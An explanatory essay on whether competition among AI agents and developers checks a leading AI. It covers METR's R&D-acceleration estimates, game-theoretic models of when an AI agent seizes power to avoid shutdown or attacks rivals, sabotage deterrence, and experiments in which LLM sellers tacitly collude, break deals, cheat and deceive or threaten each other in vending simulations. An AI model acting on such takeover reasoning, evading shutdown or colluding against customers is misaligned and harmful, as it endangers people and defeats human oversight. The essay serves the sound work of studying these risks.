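METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence on AI-assisted research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

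The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it applies to well-defined tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the pace has doubled, and if that would halve a doubling time of three and a half months, a three-month lead would make the leader about 3.3 times as capable, far short of a thousand times.

It matters more whether the rivals speed up too. A company that is three months ahead and improves twice as fast as its rival will be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. If the rival also doubles its pace, it will reach the leader's current position in six weeks instead of three months. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny suggests this may be because METR's figures understate how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other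 developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Neither explanation would settle whether Anthropic is pulling away.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that recursive self-improvement, a continuing loop of AI systems improving themselves, may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public evidence therefore suggests that the growth condition does not hold yet but could come closer to holding soon.

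All of these findings concern how fast a company improves its models. An AI agent would benefit from that speed only if it controlled or was the improved model. A government could also benefit. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that a state with a large enough lead in AI could interfere with its adversaries' AI development.

### How a threat can create a motive

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* asks when an AI agent would seize power from humans who might shut it down. The agent earns a reward of 1 in each period. It values a reward in the next period at *γ* times the same reward now, and there is a chance *p* in each period that humans will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, its expected future is worth

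1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If it seizes power, it pays a cost *C*, loses one period's reward and is then safe forever, which is worth

*γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing power is worth 99 − *C*, so the agent should seize power if *C* is less than about 49 periods' reward. For a less patient agent, with *γ* at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the threshold is only about 3.7. With *γ* at 0.5, the agent would not seize power even if *C* were zero and the chance of shutdown were one half.

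The model assumes that attempts to seize power always succeed. If failure would leave the patient agent with nothing, it would need at least a 51% chance of success to justify an attempt even at no cost, and at least a 61% chance at a cost of 10. Allowing for failure therefore restores the kind of threshold that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have.

The paper also argues that peace is unstable if the agent would lose nothing by seizing power, because humans who understood its incentives would shut it down first. The paper only conjectures that this extends to several AI agents. With more agents, there are more that could start a fight, but the example of the five rivals shows that adding agents can also lower each one's chance of success, and so its reason to attack.

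The formulas can also describe a leader that fears replacement by a rival instead of a shutdown by humans. With *γ* at 0.99, a leader that faces no threat gains nothing from an attack. If a rival has a 1% chance of replacing it in each period, the leader would accept a loss of up to about 49 to remove the rival for good, and at 5% it would accept up to about 82. A stronger threat of replacement therefore gives the leader a stronger motive to attack, whereas a stronger threat of entry in Baumol's market lowers prices.

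The leader may still restrain itself if doing so makes it safer. Suppose it could reduce its chance of replacement from 5% to 1% by giving up a tenth of its reward in every period, perhaps by holding less compute. This would raise the value of its future from about 17 to about 45. But removing the rival would be worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is what the leader would lose by doing so, so the threat of replacement restrains the leader only if *C* is above about 54. The law makes *C* very high for an airline. For an AI agent that the law cannot reach, *C* would depend on how quickly its rivals could defend themselves, how many there were and how much their weaknesses differed.

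## Would rivals combine against a leading AI system or make a deal with it?

In the attack model, each rival defends itself alone and nobody bargains. Real rivals might join forces against the leader or make a deal with it.

In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead tends to stay ahead, because more land supports more cities, research and soldiers, which win more land. But when several people play, the others usually ally against whoever is winning. Weaker AI systems might do the same, and together they might defeat a leader that could beat any one of them.

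### Three agents

Suppose three AI agents have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the stronger side always wins. Any two together can beat the third. If the two weaker agents promise to defend each other, the leader faces a combined strength of 7 and gains nothing by attacking.

The leader could instead offer the weakest agent a share of the middle agent's 4 units of strength in return for help eliminating it. The three agents' strengths add up to 12, so the weakest agent, which has 3, would be safe afterwards only if it had at least 6, which means receiving three of the four captured units. The leader may promise this, but once the middle agent is gone, nobody can enforce the promise, and the leader can beat the weakest agent by 5 to 3. The weakest agent should therefore refuse. It should also help contain the leader but not destroy it, because destroying it would leave the weakest agent alone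 with the stronger middle agent.

So there is a reasonable case for expecting containment, if the weaker agents look this far ahead and act in time. The leader will outweigh the other two combined within four years if it grows by 20% a year and they grow by 10%, or immediately if it doubles in strength while theirs stays the same.

### How often have states combined against a leader?

Political scientists use the term "balancing" for states' efforts to stop one state from dominating the rest. According to balance-of-power theory, states usually respond to such a threat by balancing, and they usually succeed. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where the theory originated. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined cases beyond modern Europe.

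The introduction to a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains the group's method. They wrote eight case studies of state systems that were premodern or outside Europe, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient China and India. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might come to dominate the system. Joining that state against a local enemy did not count. They examined how states behaved as well as who won, so that failed attempts to balance would still partly support the theory.

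In these cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means that one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. The researchers did not draw their cases at random, so the study is better evidence that balancing can fail than of how often it does. But it fits a wider reassessment of balance-of-power theory. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, a review essay in *World Politics*, concludes that its stronger versions cannot survive the evidence, though a weak version might.

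Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why coalitions fail. Every threatened state benefits if someone stops the leader, so each is tempted to leave that to others. A state on the leader's border may prefer mild domination to destruction. The leader can offer some states a reward for staying out, the offer that the agent with 3 should have refused. States may also be unsure who the real threat is, and states that combined against an old empire sometimes cleared the way for a new one.

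Europe may have escaped domination partly because new powers kept entering its state system. The historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that states on the edge of the system, notably Russia and the United States, came in to offset whichever power was rising at its centre. These states are the closest parallel to potential market entrants in the history of states, but they offset the rising power by actually entering, and they were already large when they did.

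Whether rivals combine against a leader also depends on what kind of power it is. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) found that over five centuries, coalitions often formed against a leading power within Europe but much less often against the world's leading sea power. More states allied with the leading sea power than against it, and the more dominant it was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Levy and Thompson suggest that sea powers wanted access to markets more than other great powers' territory. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), found that even in Europe, states combined against land powers that were close to hegemony but not against weaker leaders.

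An AI agent that grew by selling useful services might therefore provoke little opposition until it was very strong. If it also grew fast, a coalition that waited as long as European states did could be too late to stop it. Rival AI agents could agree on a plan far more quickly than ancient kings, but the leader could make separate offers to each of them just as quickly. An AI agent may also gain more from conquest than an ancient empire did, because the empire had to govern the people it conquered, while the agent might run more copies of itself on the chips it captured.

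### Why a deal might fail

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so two parties that know roughly how a fight would end should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to find one. The same reasoning applies to any two parties with no court to settle their disputes.

Suppose two AI agents both want a stock of computing power worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The leader has an 80% chance of winning. On average it would get 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight, and the rival would get 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives the leader more than 70 and less than 90 is better for both than fighting.

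*Private information* is the first of Fearon's two main obstacles. Suppose the leader still puts its chance at 80%, but the rival has a new defence that the leader doesn't know about and puts its own at 50%. The leader now wants at least 70 and the rival at least 40, which is more than there is to share. The rival could announce its defence, but a weak rival would say the same thing to get better terms, so the leader has little reason to believe it. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If an agent revealed the software flaw it planned to exploit, the other could fix it.

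This problem may be worse for AI than for armies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two states might go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that satellites can help estimate the size of a data centre but not what the AI inside it can do.

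The second obstacle to a deal is *inability to commit*, which can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. The leader's chance of winning is 80% today but will fall to 50% as the rival catches up. If the leader fights now, it can expect 80 − 10 = 70. If it waits, the rival will be able to expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight and cannot commit now to accepting less, so the leader can hope for at most 60. The leader therefore does better to fight now.

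Both sides would prefer a deal that permanently gave the leader 75. The rival would keep 25, whereas a fight today would give it only 10. But once the rival has caught up, it can demand at least 40, and the leader knows this. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fights because it expects to have to accept worse terms later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

He also describes a remedy in which the rising side gives up some of the sources of its new strength. If the rival handed over enough chips to keep the leader's chance at 65%, the leader could get as much as 75 by waiting. The rival would have to transfer the chips before it caught up, and in a way it could not easily reverse.

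The same problem can make the weaker side attack. If the leader's chance of winning were about to rise from 50% to 95%, the rival would get 40 by fighting now and at most 15 by waiting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states would be in this position if one of them were close to building superintelligence. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier promise, so its rivals might prefer to fight first, even though they would accept a guaranteed share of the benefits.

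A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose each agent has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30% chance if the other does. Each can expect to get 60 by attacking first, so again no division of 100 satisfies both. Dealing with each other repeatedly does not help if the first fight permanently eliminates the loser. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has often caused wars, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, yet their countries had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

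Even if two parties could not share world domination itself, they could share its benefits or draw lots for it, as some Mafia families did for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are also commitment problems. Drawing lots, for example, would work only if the loser accepted the result.

### Does it help if nobody knows who is ahead?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that agents are less likely to attack if they don't know which of them leads, but in Fearon's account, missing information can cause a war. The table helps show how both can be right. A deal is possible when the two sides' minimum demands add up to less than 100.

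| Situation | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the leader has an 80% chance | 70 | 10 | Yes |
| Neither knows who leads, and each puts its chance at 50% | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| The leader puts its chance at 80%, and the rival puts its own at 50% | 70 | 40 | No |
| Whoever strikes first has a 70% chance | 60 | 60 | No |
| The leader's chance will fall from 80% to 50% | 70 now | 40 later | No |

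Rivals have as much room for a deal when they are equally ignorant as when they are equally informed. Bargaining can break down when each side knows something the other doesn't and their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider agents that are equally ignorant and therefore cautious. These agents can also build a defence, an option that Fearon's simple example leaves out. If both do so because of their ignorance, they get peace without an agreement.

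In practice, though, secrecy between agents would probably not leave them equally ignorant, because each would still know a good deal about itself. An agent that knew it was unusually capable could infer that it was probably ahead, while the other might have its own reasons for confidence. Secrecy would then create the disagreement in the third row.

Sharing information could make a deal possible in the third row. It would not help in the last two rows, because both sides already know everything relevant but neither can rely on the other to keep a deal.

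### Threats of sabotage

A weaker party can hold back a leader without defeating it, by damaging what the leader is building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can already do this to each other. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, others could sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in the training of its models and going as far as strikes on data centres. They would have a motive whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI, since either could threaten their survival. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

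The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a state would act before its rival completed its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can therefore work even if nobody could tell who had carried out the sabotage. In one respect, the threat of sabotage resembles the threat of entry more than the threat of war, because the leader can avoid it by not trying to dominate.

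Hendrycks and Khoja reply to several critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100, sabotage stops 90% of attempts, and an attempt uses resources worth 5. Trying is then worth 5 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state tries.

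Hendrycks and Khoja would apply the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all AI research done with no human involvement. A state could then continue to develop AI in safer ways, and if doing so were worth 30, the dangerous attempt would no longer be attractive. The threat works because the state has this safer development to lose, so it would do little to deter a state that was already too far behind to benefit from the safer methods.

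Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. AI-assisted research has not sped up nearly enough to support the shorter estimate, but this is limited evidence about research done without people.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could observe the other's projects well enough and had the means to disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that states must believe the threat is real, and that a state unable to carry out sabotage might see few other ways to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja accept something close to this, saying that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war. The LessWrong post *The Jackpot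 Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* goes further, denying that the threats lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. It argues that more miscalculation is likely as a result.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous anyway, and that agreed inspections and clear warnings would reduce the danger. *Against racing to AGI* also concedes that racing carries its own risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's response is a fair answer to critics who would let the race continue, but a less convincing argument for choosing sabotage over an agreement to slow down. They doubt, however, that wary rivals would accept such an agreement unless someone could enforce it.

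Threats of sabotage might also deter AI agents from training much stronger successors, because that takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. The threats would probably do less to restrain an agent that is already running on many scattered computers and gathering money and access, because there is no comparable target to sabotage.

### Would peace among AI systems protect people?

European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. These powers kept one another in check, but a local ruler would have been badly mistaken to expect the same protection from treaties with them. AI systems could likewise restrain one another while dividing up what humans hold, much as sellers that tacitly collude profit at their customers' expense.

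Taking from humans could even help AI systems avoid fighting each other. In the commitment example, the leader gets 70 by fighting and at most 60 by waiting. If the two agents seized computing power from people and the leader kept a part of it worth 15, it could get up to 75 by waiting, and the agents might avoid a war. European diplomats had a similar practice they called compensation. When one state gained territory, the others expected to gain some too, and Fearon explains this as a way to remove the motive for preventive war.

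The main reply is that AI systems might need human help against each other. This would give people the influence as coalition partners that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for. Suppose two AI systems have strengths of 5 and 4, and humans have a strength of 2. The weaker system can hold off the stronger one only with human support, which the stronger one wants to prevent, so both have a reason to offer people good terms.

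Humans could easily lose this influence. If both agents tripled in strength and humans did not, the weaker agent and the humans together would have 14 against the leader's 15, so human support would no longer affect which agent wins. Adding rivals can have the same effect. If a third agent of strength 4 joined the original two, any two agents could beat the other one even if humans took its side. The agents would then not need to bid for human support, although the leader would be more constrained than before.

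People would be in a stronger position if some of the agents shared people's values and refused to join a deal against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several systems to one partly because they hope for this, but they allow that people might be safer accepting the risk of a single winner if wars between AI systems were likely to last a long time.

Humans can bargain with their labour as well as their fighting strength. While AI systems all still depend on people to make chips and keep power stations running, people can withhold that work. However, the colonial powers also depended on local labour, and they often took it by force.

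## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments?

The AI agents in models of attack and bargaining are hypothetical. Since late 2023, researchers have also had real language models compete, mostly as sellers in small simulated markets. These experiments study AI agents rather than the companies that develop them. But each agent works for a made-up firm, and in most of the experiments it can only set a price.

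### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use a game that the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used in 2020 to study simpler pricing programs. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round they set their prices at the same time, without talking to each other. Some customers prefer one product and some the other, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its sales. If a seller charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, the number of customers out of 100 who buy from the seller is

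100 × *e*^(8 − 4*p*) / (*e*^(8 − 4*p*) + *e*^(8 − 4*r*) + 1),

where the 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing.

The competitive benchmark, which the papers call the Nash price, is the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. In this game it is 1.47, and each seller earns about 22 a round. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 on each. Two separate sellers would find it hard to stay at 1.92, because either could cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 41 in that round, leaving the other with 20.

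In tacit collusion, sellers keep their prices high without an agreement, because each expects its rival to retaliate if it cuts its price. Suppose that after any cut from 1.92, both sellers charge 1.47 forever. The seller that cuts its price gains about 7 once, then loses about 11 in every later round. Keeping its price at 1.92 is better for the seller if it values a profit in the next round at least 39% as much as the same profit now.

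Some of the papers report a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark. A price of 1.70 would give an index of about 0.5.

### High prices without instructions to collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two copies of GPT-4 play this game for 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit, but not how demand worked, how to treat its competitor or that the competitor was also an AI. In every round, each copy saw the results of up to 100 earlier rounds and notes it had written to itself.

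Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. The "profit prompt" repeated that profit came first. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged the model to experiment and included the point that a seller usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices were above the competitive benchmark with both prompts. They were much higher with the profit prompt, and the sellers' total profits came close to the monopoly level. In some runs the sellers even charged more than a monopolist would, which lowers profits.

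GPT-4 sometimes warned against starting a price war in its notes. To see whether these warnings affected its prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an earlier round, replaced the model's notes with such a warning and let it choose again. It chose substantially higher prices than before. They also found high prices with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied language models acting as firms that choose how much to produce, after which the market sets the price. The models produced less than the competitive amount, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level. (The paper's abstract gives the increase as 200%, which would be three times the competitive level.) The models could also invest in lowering their costs, and these investments were much closer to the best choice than their output was. This suggests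 that they did not produce too little just because they were bad at maximising profit. They held back output, which keeps the price up for every firm, but still invested in lower costs, which gave each firm an advantage of its own.

Competitors can also avoid each other altogether. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that firms run by language models and selling several products divide the market among themselves without communicating. These firms behaved much like the students in Dasgupta's experiment who stayed out of each other's home markets.

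### Would a rival answer a price cut?

AI sellers may charge high prices because they misjudge the market, not because they expect rivals to punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues found that each seller tended to lower its price after the other did, which looks like punishment. But a seller that maximizes only its current profit would also partly match a price cut.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) directly tested whether sellers punish price cuts. Tran and Yu copied a market mid-run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the other seller's behaviour in the copy and the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63, a rival that matches cuts will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original. A rival that maximises its current profit would follow only 29% to 44% of the cut. Tran and Yu counted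 a response as punishment if it was stronger than this and the cut was unprofitable.

Of nine language-model sellers with no special training for the game, only one, GPT-5.2 in Fish and colleagues' version of the game, punished price cuts. Only two of its eight runs looked like a cartel. Others seemed to follow fixed rules that had little to do with their rival. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

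Both results could be right. An agent may keep its price high because it expects a price war that its rival would never start. A leading AI agent might likewise hold back because it overestimates how strongly its rivals would respond, but it would probably stop holding back the first time it tested their response.

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model to play the game by rewarding choices that led to higher profits. What it learned depended on its opponent:

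- Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its costs, which kept its price near the competitive benchmark.
- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to charge about the monopoly price. It did not learn to punish cuts.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, it did this well enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

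When Tran and Yu paired copies of the trained models, those that had faced a copying rival could earn the same high profits as those that had faced an undercutting one, but only those that had faced the undercutting rival could defend their profits. The behaviour of two cooperating agents may therefore be weak evidence of how either would respond if the other stopped cooperating.

### More sellers and different sellers

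In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs for each condition, and told the agents how much to value future profits. Two agents that cared only about the current round charged the competitive price of 1.47. Two patient agents charged 1.80, or 22% more. With three, four and five patient agents, they report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level.

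These percentages are all relative to 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so the table also shows percentages relative to the competitive price for the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
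| Three | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| Five | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but their lowest price in the last round was still about 15% above the competitive level. Adding sellers beyond the third weakened tacit collusion, but less than the original percentages suggest.

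Differences between two sellers often had a larger effect than an additional seller.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies of the same model | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient and an impatient agent | 10% |
| A language model and a simpler program that was still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one of which could not see its rival's past prices | 7% |
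| A language model and a simpler program that had stopped learning | 2% |

The simpler program used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. It did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices stable. The larger and smaller models took more than twice as long to settle on a price as identical models did. Eventually, though, the larger one set a steady price and the smaller one followed.

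Unequal data matters because a seller that cannot see its rival's prices may not notice a cut. In the earlier example, the seller did not cut its price if it valued the next round's profit at 39% or more of this round's. If its rival noticed only one cut in four, that threshold would rise to 72%. Similarly, if two AI agents leave each other's compute alone, either would have less reason to keep doing so if it could take some without the other noticing.

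Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, and hiding one seller's past prices from the other lowered this only to 42%. A simple instruction in the prompt to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. Two patient agents given this instruction charged 29% less than the competitive price and made almost no profit.

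The choice of model matters too. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies and as little reasoning as each model allowed. Lee measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured, averaged over 20 runs:

- Four Claude sellers captured 79%.
- Four Gemini sellers captured 72%.
- Four DeepSeek sellers captured 24%.
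- Four GPT sellers captured none. Their average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing.

A market with one seller of each kind captured about 2%, but a market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92%, more than either model did on its own. Overall, Lee found no significant difference between mixed markets and markets with a single model. Having several developers may therefore do little to make AI agents compete if the agents behave similarly.

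Gemini did the most to keep prices high in the mixed markets, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude lowered their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts, which fits Tran and Yu's finding that rivals rarely punish. Similarly, if an AI agent took less power than it could, its rivals might take the rest.

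The same model can behave differently depending on how its user sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest gets every customer, which normally drives prices down almost to cost. Agents that chose one price every round after seeing the full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to use each of several prices. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. Results from one set-up are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat its rivals in general.

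### Adding a third seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used the model DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and tried three ways to bring prices down: warning the sellers that a regulator was watching, deducting a penalty from their profits when they kept prices high, and adding a third seller that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in every round. The table shows the average collusion index.

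| Condition | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.569 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 0.242 | −0.044 |
| Penalty | 0.080 | −0.091 |
| Third seller | −0.367 | −0.571 |

The third seller had the largest effect. With the profit prompt, the two language models' average price fell from 1.73 to about 1.33. Garra used a single model, ran each condition only seven times per prompt, and describes the results as exploratory.

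A third seller would lower prices even if nobody had been colluding, because it gives customers another choice. The competitive price for the two language models fell from 1.47 to 1.39, and Garra's index for this condition adjusts for that. That drop accounts for about a fifth of the fall in actual prices. The rest came from the two models giving up their high prices and then pricing below the new competitive level. Garra does not think this is necessarily a good result, since it may reflect too much competitive pressure.

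This third seller was an actual competitor that took customers in every round, and the other two could not keep it out or make it leave. Garra's experiment therefore does not show whether the language models would have lowered their prices in response to a seller that could enter the market but had not yet done so.

A third seller lowered prices in Garra's experiment, but three sellers charged more than two in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. The models and set-ups were different, but the most likely explanation is that Keppo and colleagues' third seller was another patient copy of the same model, while Garra's ignored what the others did. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) provides some theoretical support. It shows that prices among AI sellers fall when some sellers switch to simple rules that do about as well, over time, as the best fixed price would have done.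 Such a seller can win a substantial share of the market however many competitors it has. If this carries over to AI systems more generally, a rival is most useful as a check when it does not respond to the leader's attempts to avoid competition.

### Entry, predation and competing businesses

To test potential entry, an experiment would need one AI agent in the market and another outside it that could pay to enter after seeing the first agent's price. Researchers could then vary the sunk cost and how quickly the incumbent can respond, the two conditions that matter most in the theory of contestable markets. No such experiments seem to exist yet. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored dominance and entry in markets for AI agents, and it proposes a simulated market that could host these experiments.

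Research on predatory pricing, in which a dominant seller cuts its prices to keep newcomers out or drive competitors away, has a similar gap. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) studies this with pricing programs that learn by trial and error, and reports that almost no earlier work had looked for it among algorithms, although many papers cover collusion. In the pricing games, an AI seller also cannot buy a competitor or cut off its access to customers.

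*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) bears more directly on accumulation. Its AI agents competed for work in a simulated labour market. Unlike human freelancers, who run out of hours, the agents could work on many jobs at once, which strengthened the tendency for a few winners to take most of the work. The study did not examine in depth whether agents would bid at a loss to drive others out.

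Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has models run whole businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one of the company's tests, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The model's score is the money it has at the end.

Andon Labs has also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices once they learned that their machines would share a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. Because the models discussed prices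 openly, they were attempting an ordinary cartel rather than tacit collusion, and as is usual with cartels, nobody could enforce the deal.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says models misbehaved more in the competitive version than when they ran a machine alone. This fits the idea that rivals can provoke an agent as well as restrain it. But some of the misbehaviour, such as price fixing, requires a competitor, and the competitive version also let the models deceive and threaten each other by email. The models knew they were in a simulation and may have treated it as a game.

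*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes simulations in which a model can undermine other agents to gain an advantage. These simulations were meant to predict how often different models fail, not to measure the effect of having a rival.

### What prices can show about resource seeking

Some critics say that AI agents collude only because the experiments are artificial. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) replies that every market analysis has to simplify, so this objection would rule out studying markets at all. That reply is fair but incomplete. The experiments show that language models can keep prices high without being told to, and that the outcome depends on who their rivals are. They are much less informative about how often this would happen in real markets,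 where sellers can enter, customers can bargain and demand keeps changing.

We can learn something from prices about one resource, money. In the two-seller game, the sellers together earn about 67 a round at the monopoly price and 45 at the competitive price. So if AI agents compete hard on price, they take about a third less from their customers.

However, the agents in the pricing games cannot spend their profits. They cannot buy computers, hire help or make themselves harder to replace, so a seller that earned a lot in round 100 has no more power in round 101. Deshpande and Jacobson's agents could invest, but only up to a cap, and the benefits lasted one round. The games therefore exclude the accumulation that would make an AI agent hard to challenge later. Low prices could even accompany more accumulation, as they do when an incumbent builds extra capacity to keep a newcomer out.

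The agents' instructions also limit what these experiments can show. Researchers tell the agents to maximise profit, and Vending-Bench scores them on their final bank balance, so an agent that collects as much money as possible is doing what it was asked to do. Resource seeking is more worrying when an agent acquires things its task does not require, as in the tests by Azarm and colleagues, but those agents had no rivals.

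A more useful experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers could give an agent an ordinary job and access to a shared supply of compute, then vary only whether a second agent might arrive and claim some of it. If the first agent took less compute when a rival might arrive, the potential rival would have restrained it. If it took more than the job needed, or tried to lock the rival out, the threat would have made it more dangerous.

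## Are today's AI developers exposed to new entrants?

AI developers compete for chips, staff and customers, and this year's earnings fund next year's capabilities, which was not true of the agents in the pricing experiments. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other language model, and OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together took 69% of the spending on generative AI. Korinek and Vipra report in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Users who compared the best models from the first-ranked and fourth-ranked developers preferred the first-ranked developer's model only about 58% of the time.

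Korinek and Vipra described this competition as fierce, but they doubted that it would last.

### What a newcomer has to pay for

Training a general-purpose model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Adapting it to a particular job, such as writing medical notes, is a smaller fixed cost, and answering each request costs little. A developer with many customers therefore has a lower training cost per customer, and it can serve programmers, lawyers and travel agents with the same model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such spending had been roughly tripling every year.

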